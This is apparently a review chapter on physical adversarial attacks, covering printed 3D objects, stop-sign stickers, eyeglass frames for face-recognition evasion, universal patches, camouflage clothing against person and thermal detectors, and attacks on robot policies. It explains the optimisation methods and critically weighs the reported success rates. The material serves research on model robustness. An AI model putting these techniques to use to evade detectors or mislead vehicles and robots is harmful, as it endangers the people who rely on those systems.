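Testing only two printed objects limits what the results imply about how well such attacks usually work. With 100 photographs, chance alone puts the turtle's true success rate somewhere between roughly 73% and 88%, but the baseball's measured rate was only 59%, and rates varied widely among the simulated textures. Athalye and colleagues gave no simulated rate for either printed texture, so it is unclear whether the baseball's texture lost its effect in printing or was already weak.

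Athalye and colleagues took the photographs while walking round the objects and moving them up and down. They pointed out that these views, unlike the simulated ones, were not drawn at random from a defined distribution. Keeping the object well framed and well lit could make the attack look more effective, or less effective because the classifier would also see the object's true features clearly.

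Claims about the turtle have also tended to overstate the results. Guo and colleagues say the classifier mistakes it for a rifle from "virtually any perspective", but about one photograph in six got a different wrong label, and two photographs got the right one. The attack's success rate is 82% if the attacker wants a false rifle alarm, and 98% if the attacker only wants to stop the classifier from recognising the turtle.

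The range of distances is the narrowest part of the design. The farthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas Lu and colleagues photographed their signs from distances that differed by a factor of three, and a car approaching a real sign covers a much wider range than that. The turtle is good evidence about turning an object and changing the light, but it provides little evidence about approaching an object from far away, the case that the sceptics had emphasised most.

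Finally, the distribution only approximated real viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues called their model of rendering and photography crude and noted that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the distribution. In its defence, they pointed out that the classifier still labelled the turtle a "rifle" in three photographs taken under very different lighting. They suggested modelling the conditions more precisely if a firmer guarantee is needed.

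### More printed objects, and a test with the wrong renderer

In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) 3D-printed 20 objects, ten to attack ResNet-101 and ten to attack DenseNet-121. They set each object on a surface, filmed it for about 20 seconds while circling it with a phone, and ran the classifier on 200 frames. They then repeated this on two other backgrounds. They had optimised the objects using only a white background.

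The classifier that the objects were optimised against gave them the attacker's label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the background. The average was 83% for ResNet-101 and 82% for DenseNet-121, close to the turtle's figure, so the turtle's result was probably not luck. Frames a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, though, so each object's 200 frames gave fewer than 200 independent views.

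Their method reconstructs each object from photographs as a small neural network that stores its shape and colours, then changes the network's parameters, whereas the original method changed the colour of each surface point. They also moved points on the surface slightly, which made little difference to success against the attacked classifiers (from 91.6% to 89.0% on ResNet-101 and from 94.3% to 96.7% on DenseNet-121). Changing the shape alone rarely made a classifier output the attacker's chosen label if the object still had to look natural.

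To test the effect of inaccurate simulation, Huang and colleagues also rendered the finished objects in two programs not used in the optimisation. Attack success against ResNet-101 fell from 89.0% to 83.9% in Blender and 60.7% in MeshLab. Against DenseNet-121, it fell from 96.7% to 88.8% in Blender and 74.7% in MeshLab. They described this as no significant degradation, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 28 and 22 points in MeshLab. The attack succeeded more often in real photographs than in MeshLab, so switching renderers can reduce success more than moving from a renderer to the real world.

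Attackers can also optimise an object's shape. *MeshAdv* (2018) altered both the shapes and the textures of computer models, starting from models of a single constant colour. Shape matters most against sensors that do not record colour. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* lists an attack by Cao and colleagues, who 3D-printed obstacles with optimised shapes to fool LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

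An attack designed with a 3D model can still fail when the view changes. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) notes that some attacks of this kind had worked only under assumptions such as a fixed camera. The renderer lets the attacker calculate gradients for any view, but the attacker still has to sample many views.

An attacker can also project patterns onto an object instead of painting it, as in *VIPA* (2026). Earlier inconspicuous projector attacks modelled one fixed view. *VIPA* simulates the projector and camera for many views, and its patterns fooled several classifiers from different positions. *SABER* (2025) uses objects designed to disrupt a detector's perception of other vehicles without touching them, rather than to hide the objects.

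### Robots and cars

Recent attacks target models that process images of an object over time, such as the ones that steer robots. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements, for a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The policy was meant to guide the arm to a target such as a soup can, and they optimised textures to make the arm go to a different object instead.

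Robot simulators don't return gradients. Lee and colleagues therefore used the simulator to draw the scene and a second, differentiable renderer to draw only the adversarial object, then combined the two images. This is *Mx* + *b* on a larger scale, with the simulator supplying the background. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same method against vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as pictures. They copied the object's position and the lighting from one renderer to the other at every step so that the two images would match.

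Chen and colleagues also weighted the average towards frames where the scene was changing quickly, as judged by a separate image network. In a task of several hundred frames, a few moments, such as the start of a grasp, largely determine whether the robot succeeds, and the weighting was meant to make the texture strongest at those moments. The highest task failure rate they report, from experiments in simulation and on a real robot, is 96.7%.

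Lee and colleagues compared a flat patch with a solid object, optimising both in the same pipeline so that only their shape differed. They counted how often the simulated arm went to the adversarial object. From within 10 degrees of head-on, it went to the patch 73% of the time and to the solid object 78%. Between 70 and 90 degrees, where a flat pattern looks very narrow, the rates were 11% and 34%. A solid shape clearly helps, but the object still lost more than half its effect at the steepest angles, even after optimisation over many angles.

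The real trials used a cube and a cylinder with printed textures, and a Fetch robot ran 30 times with each object in each of two settings. The arm went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. With only 30 trials per case, each real result could easily be off by 15 points or more, but all four were lower than their simulated counterparts.

Vehicles are the other main target. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimised a texture to hide a car from object detectors. They simulated views from 36 directions round the car, at six camera elevations, in four kinds of daylight and at distances from 5 to 40 metres, a far wider range than the turtle's. Their renderer models how a surface reflects both direct light and light from its surroundings. For the physical test, they printed the texture on film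 and wrapped it round a 1:18 scale model.

| Work | Real object | What counts as success | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 20 printed objects | attacker's label | 89.0% and 96.7% (100 objects) | 83.1% and 82.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | cube and cylinder | arm goes to the object | 71.6% to 76.2% | 50.0% to 73.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | scale-model car | detector's confidence falls below 50% | 76.8% to 82.1% | 65.7% to 72.8% |

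The rows do not rank the methods because their success criteria differ. In particular, lowering a detector's confidence below 50% is easier than producing one chosen label. Within each row, the loss between simulation and reality is mostly between 5 and 15 points, with two cases of about 22 in Lee and colleagues' second setting. The iterative attacks of 2016 lost far more when Kurakin and colleagues photographed their prints.

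Liu and colleagues regard differentiable rendering combined with EOT as a fairly mature answer to changes of light, angle and distance, and see attacks on unfamiliar models as the harder problem. Their method still needed a correction for the hidden side of the car. As with the turtle, the classifier or detector gives no gradient for that side, but the penalty that keeps the texture smooth acts on the whole surface at every step, so it gradually erased patterns on whichever side was out of view. Freezing the hidden parts raised success by 9 to 10 points. Dropping the smoothness penalty altogether lowered success by 13 to 14 points, because fine noise is lost when the car is photographed.

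Distance causes a similar conflict. Only coarse patterns are visible from far off, while fine detail helps close up, and optimising for both at once gives a muddled pattern. Lee and colleagues sampled distant views first and moved gradually to near ones. In simulation, this lured the arm in 80% of runs, compared with 74% when they sampled all distances evenly and 67% when they began with near views. The order of sampling therefore matters as well as the choice of views, but EOT as Athalye and colleagues described it has no such order.

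Light that changes during the task still weakens the attack. Under five fixed light levels, from dim to bright, Lee and colleagues' real objects lured the arm in 47% to 57% of trials. When a monitor cast shifting light on the scene, the rate fell to 37% in one setting and 33% in the other. Moving the object partway through the task gave rates of 47% and 40%, and covering 40% to 70% of it gave 43% and 37%.

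## Stickers, printed patches and eyeglass frames

Athalye and colleagues spread their attack over the whole surface of an object and tried to keep the object looking normal. Other researchers changed only a small area, such as a few patches of a road sign or the front of a pair of glasses, but changed it as much as they liked.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) shows why an attacker might give up on invisibility. On a computer, a program that could alter every pixel of a photographed face fooled a face-recognition network every time, with an average change of 1.7 colour steps per pixel. Printing and scanning such patterns introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, about 13 times the size of the change. Because a faint pattern is lost among these errors, the attacker needs a bolder one that people can see but will take for something ordinary, such as graffiti,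 spectacles or a loud shirt.

### How the search for a sticker works

Eykholt and colleagues start from the usual digital problem for one photograph *x*. They look for a change δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)

The loss *J* is small when the classifier *f* gives the attacker's label *y*, and λ sets the penalty for a large change. Their full method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises

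λ‖*M*·δ‖ + NPS + E[*J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·δ)), *y*)]

The mask *M* is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the classifier's input. Multiplying by it confines the change to the chosen area, leaving the background and most of the sign as they were. The average E runs over many pictures *xᵢ* of the sign, as in EOT, but these include real photographs taken from different distances and angles as well as synthetic variations. The alignment function *Tᵢ* fits the sticker to each picture. If the sign leans left in picture 12, *T*₁₂ leans the sticker left too, so the search works on one physical sticker rather than a separate pattern for each photograph.

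Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score (NPS). To see how it behaves, suppose a printer could make only three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from black (0) to white (1).

| Shade in the pattern | Distances to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Product | Distance to the nearest printable shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.2 |
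| 1.0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

A pattern made of these three shades scores 0 + 0.024 + 0.045 = 0.069, and the search can lower that by moving the second and third shades towards printable ones. The shade 0.3 is twice as far from the nearest printable shade as pure white is, but its penalty is only about half as large, because the product depends on every shade in the palette and not just the nearest. The score therefore identifies printable colours reliably but is only a rough guide to how badly other colours will print.

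Sharif and colleagues found which colours a real printer could reproduce by printing a chart that covered a fifth of all the colours a screen can show, then photographing it. The photograph contained more than 10,000 distinct colours, too many to compare with every pixel, so they reduced them to 30 representative ones.

Printers also get printable colours wrong, which the score doesn't measure. To correct for this, Sharif and colleagues recorded the colour printed for each colour they requested, then used that record to choose which colours to request. If requesting a red of 0.9 produces 0.8, they would request 0.9 wherever the pattern needs 0.8.

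Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the stickers affected success, but gave no figures. To choose the position, they first optimised a change that could cover the whole sign, penalising the sum of its absolute values (the L1 norm). This penalty pushes most of the changes to zero, so the ones that remain show where the classifier is easiest to mislead. They then placed a graffiti-shaped mask over those areas and optimised again with the L2 norm, which penalises large changes more heavily and so spreads the change across the mask.

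### Stop signs in the laboratory and from a car

The two attacked classifiers were small by the standards of the field. LISA-CNN, named after an American road-sign dataset, had three convolutional layers and classified 17 kinds of sign with 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German dataset in which Eykholt and colleagues had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

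In the laboratory they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). The angles went up to 60 degrees at the closest distance, but from 25 feet onwards every photograph was head-on. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's label and also labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. This rule avoids the flaw in Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rate, which credited the attack with mistakes the classifier also made on clean prints.

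For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it along a straight track at up to 20 miles an hour. They classified every tenth frame, and using every fifteenth made no significant difference.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Attacker's label | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, subtle changes | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
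| Stickers like graffiti, reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

With 15 photographs per design, each one changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. The 66.67% for graffiti means that it worked in 10 photographs. The positions of the five failures are more informative than the total. Four were at 5 feet, and the other was at 10 feet and an angle of 30 degrees. The graffiti worked in every photograph taken from 15 to 40 feet.

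Lu and colleagues had predicted nearly the opposite, that an attack would fade with distance and leave the car with mostly correct readings. Part of the explanation is probably that black and white blocks keep their shape when an image loses detail. The test also contributed, because cropping the photographs by hand undid much of the effect of distance before the images reached the classifier. As the first section described, the abstract-art stickers' targeted success fell by 20 to 30 points when the crops were partly random. The distant photographs also had the mildest angles.

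Some of the successes were narrow. The abstract-art stickers fooled LISA-CNN in all 15 photographs, but at 5 feet and 45 degrees the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The results on GTSRB-CNN did not change smoothly with angle. At 10 feet, it classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence from head-on and 77% from 30 degrees, but as "Stop" with 75% confidence from 15 degrees. A test from a few positions can easily overstate or understate how well an attack works.

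The same method worked on household objects. A sticker on a microwave oven made Inception v3 classify the oven as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs taken from 2 to 20 feet. A sticker on a coffee mug made it classify the mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14 photographs taken from 8 to 32 inches. In the other four, all taken from 24 inches or more, it classified the mug as a pitcher.

The road-sign work by Eykholt and colleagues met more of the limits on a physical attacker than most studies have. The pattern stayed on a real, full-sized sign, used colours a printer could make, and worked across a good range of distances and some angles. However, the researchers relaxed the requirement that nobody notice the change, and they didn't test whether a system could find the sign in the scene, because a person cropped the photographs perfectly. They also had the classifiers' weights, and they didn't control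 the light. If a car classified signs by majority vote over every tenth frame, a success rate of 84.8% would be more than enough to win the vote, but production cars may well not work this way.

### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues had used the same techniques against face recognition a year earlier. Their attacker wants either to dodge recognition, by being taken for anyone else, or to impersonate a particular person. She prints a pattern on glossy paper, cuts it out and sticks it to the front of ordinary glasses, which costs about 22 cents. The frames cover about 6.5% of the network's input image.

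To impersonate person *c*, the search finds the pattern *r* that minimises

Σ loss(*f*(*x* + *r*), *c*) + κ₁·TV(*r*) + κ₂·NPS(*r*)

The sum runs over 30 to 50 photographs *x* of the attacker without the glasses, so the pattern has to work across different expressions and tilts of the head. At each step, the program also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because glasses don't always sit in the same place. For dodging, the search instead raises the loss for the attacker's own name.

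Total variation (TV) measures how abruptly the pattern changes from one pixel to the next. For each pixel, the program squares the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over the whole pattern. A plain colour scores zero, and a fine checkerboard scores very high. Cameras do not record sharp differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, so a pattern that depends on them is likely to fail. Smooth patches of colour also look more like a real pair of glasses.

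Three people tested the frames against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Without the patterned frames, the networks recognised all three in every photograph. The last column counts only photographs in which the network's confidence in the false identity exceeded a threshold that a careful operator might set (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger).

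| Network | Person | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier than impersonation because any of 9 or 142 wrong names will do, depending on the network, while impersonation requires one particular name. The exception was person C against the smaller network. None of his photographs fooled it with frames of the normal size, but 80% did with frames covering 10% of the picture. He was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

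"Accessorize to a Crime" suggested that a success rate of one in six might be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts. If each try were independent, five tries at 16% would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, but frames from a single session are far from independent. Neither of the two weak impersonations ever passed the confidence threshold, so a door that enforced the threshold would have stayed shut.

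The attack was limited to a small area and printable colours, but the viewing conditions were the weakest part of the test because viewpoint and light hardly varied. The three people stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Sharif and colleagues said that these conditions suit a system inside a building but not a camera in the street.

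Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues covered a wider range of conditions in a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). Instead of adjusting the colours of one pair of frames, they trained a network, the generator, to produce frames. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell the generator's frames from 16,680 images made from real designs. At each training step, one signal pushed the generator towards frames that the discriminator would accept as real and another towards frames that fool the face-recognition network, weighted one to three. The objective no longer needed a printability penalty because they had converted the colours of the real designs to ones their printer could make before training.

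To handle head movement, Sharif and colleagues 3D-printed a pair of frames with green markers, photographed each attacker 45 times while the attacker moved, and used the markers to place the generated pattern correctly in every photograph. On average the head covered about 13 degrees up and down, 17 degrees from side to side and 4 degrees of tilt. That is similar to the average difference in head pose between two random pictures from PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs, but far smaller than the range for Athalye and colleagues' turtle, which was optimised for any rotation.

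Sharif and colleagues made the networks harder to fool than before. In an early test, ordinary-looking glasses from a generator with no training in deception were enough to dodge a 143-person network 27% of the time. Retraining the networks on faces with glasses added cut this figure to about 5%. Against four retrained networks, the new eyeglass frames let three people dodge recognition in 81% to 100% of video frames, about 97% on average. The 2016 method averaged about 67% on the same networks and failed completely against three of them for one man, whom normal-sized frames had also failed to help in 2016. With the new eyeglass frames, he dodged recognition 81% to 100% of the time.

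For impersonation, the new frames had an average success rate of about 68%, compared with 31% for the old method. Rates ranged from 3% for one pairing of attacker and target to 100% for two others. Counting only confident matches lowers the average to 37%, and four of the 12 pairings never produced a confident match.

The 68% average also leaves out some failures. When a randomly chosen target didn't work, usually because the pattern needed colours close to pure black or white, the attackers picked another at random, and the results table covers only the last target each of them tried. They tried 22 targets in total, and the table reports 12. If the 10 abandoned targets counted as zero, the average would be about 37%, so an attacker who has to impersonate one specific person should expect a success rate considerably below 68%.

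A separate experiment used a dimmer to vary the room's brightness from roughly that of a dim corridor to that of a well-lit shop. Polynomials fitted to photographs of the eyeglass frames predicted how each printed colour would look at each level. Dodging still worked in at least 75% of images for every pairing, and impersonation worked in about 61% on average. The attackers kept their heads still, so Sharif and colleagues never tested the frames against changes in pose and light together.

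### A patch for any scene

The stop-sign stickers were designed for one sign, and each pair of frames for one face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) removed that limitation in *Adversarial Patch* with a round, brightly coloured sticker that an attacker can print and place next to almost anything, without knowing beforehand what else will be in the picture.

They define a patch operator, *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*), that takes a patch *p* and a picture *x*, applies a transformation *t* to the patch (rotating or resizing it), and pastes the result into the picture at location *l*, replacing whatever was there. The search then looks for the patch that maximises

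E[log *P*(*y* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))]

The average runs over random pictures, locations and transformations, which makes this EOT with random pictures added. Because the background changes at every step, the patch can't rely on any feature of the scene. The objective also has no term that keeps the patch close to an original, so every pixel inside it can take any value.

Brown and colleagues tested patches of each size by pasting them at random places into 400 ImageNet pictures that they had not used to make the patches, and counting how often the classifier returned the target label. They made some patches for a single network, some for five well-known networks at once, and some using four networks to test on the fifth. In all three cases, larger patches succeeded more often.

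*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises how large a patch has to be when the attacker has the model's weights. The patch has to cover about 10% of the picture to work about 90% of the time, and about 35% if it also has to look like an innocent design. A square patch covering 10% of a picture is roughly a third as wide as the picture.

Classifiers in these tests must give one label to a whole picture, so a clearly visible toaster in the corner might fairly earn the label "toaster". As a control, Brown and colleagues also pasted in a photograph of a real toaster at the same range of sizes. The photograph was far less effective than the patch at producing that label, so the patch must be doing something that a picture of the object doesn't do.

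"Adversarial Patch" proposes that the patch works because it is salient. A network trained to name the most prominent thing in a photograph learns to detect prominence, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by taking pictures that a patch had caused a network to misclassify, changing them step by step until the network returned to the right answer, and recording which pixels they had to change. If the patch had drawn the network's attention, the changes should have been concentrated there. Often they were at least as strong elsewhere in the picture, and in some cases they barely touched the patch. This weakens the salience explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the pixels that best correct an error need not be the ones that caused it.

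The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says that the patch does not resemble a real object, but Karmon and colleagues noticed fur, eyes and rough outlines of the target class in many of their own patches, almost like miniatures. These patches fit Lu, Sibai and Fabry's earlier guess that large changes work because networks recognise them as patterns. The toaster control means that looking like the target is not enough by itself.

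Karmon and colleagues studied how small a patch could be. Theirs covered 42 by 42 pixels of a 299 by 299 picture, about 2%, and sat near a corner so that it never hid the main object. When they built a patch for one picture and one position, Inception v3 gave the attacker's label in 91% of cases. Moving the patch by one pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. Luo and colleagues and Athalye had found the same fragility in changes spread thinly over a whole picture, so making a change large and visible does not prevent it.

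Averaging over positions and pictures during training makes a patch work on new pictures. Karmon and colleagues drew a random picture and a random location at each training step, and produced 14 patches that worked on pictures not used in training. They also tested how much a patch loses when its colours are limited to values that a picture can hold. When they allowed values brighter than white or darker than black, which no camera can record, the patch produced the attacker's label as the top answer in 89% of attempts, and 43% of attempts reached 90% confidence. With the limit, the figures were 74.1% and 28.3%, a loss of about 15 points on each measure before any printer or lens was involved.

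Success depended heavily on the target class. Patches meant to produce the label "baseball" worked on well over 90% of pictures from many classes, while those for "volcano" mostly worked on less than 20%. Karmon and colleagues guessed that classes with a distinctive local texture are easier to fake in a small square than classes that depend on the shape of the whole scene.

Brown and colleagues printed their adversarial patch as a sticker on a standard colour printer. The network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside it. They did not report how often the sticker worked across physical scenes. It also worked on a phone app whose network they had not trained against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They thought this weaker result might be because they had not optimised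 for printable colours. They advised anyone printing the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

The patch therefore met the requirements of position, size and unknown background better than any earlier attack. But it relaxed the printability requirement, and its training only rotated and resized a flat image, so it was not trained for views from the side.

### Distance, blur and clothing

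Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to have little effect on an object detector, which reports each object in a scene separately and would presumably report a toaster as well. Someone who wants to hide from a detector has to carry the pattern on their body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the usual method, which pastes a patch onto every person in a set of training photographs and lowers the detector's scores for all of them. The box that marks each person determines where the patch goes.

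Distance is the hardest problem for a wearable patch, because its fine detail blurs as the wearer moves away, and blurs further when software shrinks the image to fit the detector. The smoothness term in the eyeglass work helps a little, but Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that it only makes the colours change gradually. They wanted flat blocks of colour with hard edges, which survive shrinking better.

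To get them, they group the pixels of the patch into superpixels, small regions of similar colour, and replace every pixel with the average colour of its region before showing the patch to the detector. Passing the detector's gradient back through the grouping is difficult, and Bagley and colleagues derived the rule for doing so. Changing one pixel in a region of *n* pixels shifts the displayed colour of every pixel in that region by 1/*n* of the change and has no effect on other regions.

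Every pixel in a region therefore receives the same signal, the average of the detector's gradient over that region. If the gradients for a region of four pixels are +1, +1, +1 and −3, the average is zero and the region doesn't change. An ordinary search would have made three pixels brighter and one much darker, producing fine detail that a few metres of distance would erase. The program regroups the pixels at every step, so the borders of the regions can move as the patch improves.

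The attack targeted YOLOv2 and was measured by average precision, which scores a detector on both finding the right objects and avoiding false alarms. The detector's results on unpatched pictures count as 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Score on a computer |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.23 |
| Earlier patch, trained with the non-printability score | 24.97 |
| The same patch, trained without the non-printability score | 44.60 |
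| Finished patch, grouped into blocks afterwards | 30.64 |
| Superpixel patch, 4,000 blocks | 22.23 |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 blocks | 16.28 |

Grouping helped only when it was done during the search, not afterwards. The attack was ineffective with fewer than about 1,000 blocks, and using more than that brought no further gain.

Dropping the penalty for unprintable colours should have made the patch at least as strong in a digital test, because it gives the attacker more freedom and nothing is printed. Instead, the patch in the third row was much weaker. One possible reason is chance differences between training runs. If so, the gap between 24.97 and 22.23 is too small to mean much.

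For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues put a digital screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. They could swap patches on the screen without moving anything, so they tested every patch with the same pose, light and position. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above and below.

The superpixel patches beat the earlier one at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved back, but the detector also became less sure of cut-outs with no patch. Lu and colleagues' stop-sign tests had the same problem, since an attack has little to suppress when the detector already struggles at long range. Scores sometimes jumped sharply from one distance to the next, which Bagley and colleagues attributed to other factors, such as the room's light and losses in the camera. The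 test also used a screen, which emits its own light and has no ink, so it didn't measure the effects of printing. When real people wore the patches and moved about, both kinds suppressed detection only some of the time and failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions.

Other recent tests cover an even narrower range of conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its worn patch was strongest 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, and tested body angles of up to 30 degrees either way. Few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites evidence that switching cameras can also strongly affect whether an attack works. *AdvScene* (2026) addresses the shortage of systematic tests by rebuilding real scenes on a computer,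 fixing one patch in place and varying the distance and pose, so that an experimenter can't favour a patch by choosing a few good camera positions.

A flat patch on the chest also doesn't work against a camera behind the wearer. Researchers responded in 2022 with patterns that repeat across a garment, so that some part of the pattern faces the camera from any side, and in 2023 with patterns optimised on a rendered 3D model of a clothed person. They can also warp the pattern at random during optimisation to imitate the way cloth folds.

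In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) build a pattern from small tiles, whose arrangement the search can adjust, and try to make it pass as ordinary camouflage. They simulate changes of viewpoint, size, light and background with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. They report an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. They then made the pattern into real clothes and tested them at various distances and angles.

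The clearest measurements in physical tests come from clothing worn in front of thermal cameras, which record heat instead of colour. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* tested the detector YOLOv9 on volunteers wearing one of three outfits.

| Clothing | Detector fails, indoors | Detector fails, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random pattern | 26.53% | 23.03% |
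| Ordinary clothes | 7.12% | 8.38% |

The random-pattern control shows that wearing something strange accounts for perhaps 15 to 20 points of the effect, and that the optimisation adds more than 50. Success dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, where the pattern became too small in the image.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) suggests that this limit can be extended. It tests clothing designed to evade detectors that combine a normal camera with a thermal one. Five volunteers walked in groups of two to four and were filmed from every angle at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The clothes evaded several detectors that merge the two images in different ways. The attack needs special materials because a thermal camera does not detect printed colour. The researchers left two rival methods out of the physical comparison because they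 could not get the materials to make them.

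## The view that fooling a model is not fooling a system

Most of the tests described so far scored a model's output on single photographs or video frames. If a sticker makes a detector miss a stop sign in 70% of frames, its per-frame success rate is 70%. An attacker usually wants system-level success, which means making the whole product act wrongly, such as making a car drive through a junction without stopping. The model is only one part of the car. Other software decides which part of the picture to examine, follows objects from frame to frame and works out when to brake. On the third view, this software stops many of the model's errors from affecting the product's behaviour, so per-frame success is a poor guide to system-level success. Unlike most tests, Lee and colleagues' robot trials recorded where the arm actually went.

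### Detectors and the stickered stop signs

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' altered stop signs. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph tested. In the videos, the detectors found the poster and sticker versions about as well as real signs. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and wrote that the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

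They attribute the difference from Eykholt and colleagues' results partly to the close cropping by hand and partly to how a detector works. A detector has to draw its own box and seldom does so exactly. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, which leaves room for a large error. The pattern therefore reaches the labelling stage shifted and stretched by an amount that changes from frame to frame. Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers also worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, so the attacker may have to change more pixels. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, which belong to a background that the attacker can't alter.

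Lu and colleagues offered much of this as speculation, and their test could not rule out a simpler explanation. Eykholt and colleagues had not designed the stickers to fool a detector, so the stickers may have failed because detectors are harder to fool, or only because an attack built on one model often fails on another. The later tests on real cars have the same ambiguity.

Two months later, Lu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN itself, but only one of their printed signs clearly worked, and its success depended heavily on distance. When their frames are added up, the detector found the altered sign in 16% of the far frames, 16% of the middle ones and 81% of the near ones. It found an ordinary sign nearby in 56%, 78% and 91%. The ordinary sign was smaller (20 inches across instead of 30), so the comparison probably understates the attack at long range, but close up the pattern hardly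 worked. When they confined the changes to one region, as a sticker would, the pattern sometimes hid a distant sign in digital images but never a nearer one. They suggested that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence.

Researchers still publish tests that skip the detector. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate close to 80% for altered signs when the attacker has the classifier's weights. The experimenters printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them and cropped the photographs before classifying them.

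### A simulated car that stopped anyway

By 2022, several groups had built printed stop signs that detectors missed in most frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether such signs would make a car drive through a junction without stopping. They used three published attacks: a version of the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues adapted for detectors in 2018, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. Together, the attacks targeted Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO.

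Wang and colleagues printed the signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them along the direction of travel, from 45 metres away to 4. They split this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found each sign in each one, using at least 400 frames every time. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign. The simulator discarded detections at random, at the miss rate measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which follows an object across frames and keeps it for a while if the detector loses it, and then to planning and control software taken from existing driving systems. For each attack, the car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

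The car stopped every time. The attacks' per-frame success rates ranged from 5% to 71% and averaged about 45%, but the system was always tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected a clean sign in 100% of frames and Zhao and colleagues' altered sign in 90.4%, which is more than enough for a tracker.

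The highest per-frame success rate, 71.2% for Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on YOLOv2, also greatly overstates the stickers' effect. Wang and colleagues counted every frame in which the detector missed the altered sign, but YOLOv2 also missed the clean sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, a clean sign would have had a success rate of about 66%.

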